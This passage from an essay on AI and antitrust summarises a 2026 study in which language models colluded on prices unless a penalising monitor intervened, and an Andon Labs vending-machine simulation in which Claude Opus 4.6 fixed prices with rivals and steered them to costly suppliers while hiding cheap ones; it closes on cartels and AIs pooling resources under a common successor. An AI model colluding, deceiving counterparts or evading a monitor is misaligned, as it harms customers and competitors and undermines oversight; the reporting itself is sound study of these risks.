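*Institutional AI* (2026), by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, comes closest to testing antitrust law on AIs. Language models, including pairs from different developers, repeatedly chose how much of a product to sell, and could raise the price by selling less. Without rules, they colluded severely in half of 90 runs. Instructing them not to collude made no reliable difference. When a separate system looked for signs of coordination and imposed penalties, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. This supports the view that enforcement matters more than good instructions. But the enforcement system could see everything the models did, and they could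 not bribe it, deceive it from outside the market or attack it.

In February 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported on a simulated contest between vending machines run by different models. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to fix prices, for example at $2.50 for standard items, but the agents shared no other aim. When one competitor ran short of stock, Claude sold it chocolate bars at a markup of more than 70%. Claude also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and kept the cheap ones secret.

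The members of a cartel cooperate where their interests overlap and remain rivals everywhere else. Iraq and Kuwait were both founding members of OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries. In 1990 Iraq accused Kuwait of pumping more than its quota and then invaded it. AIs that fixed the price of everything would be a serious problem for their customers, but they would remain independent actors. Each could still leave the agreement or turn on the others, which would be impossible for AIs that had handed their resources to a common successor.
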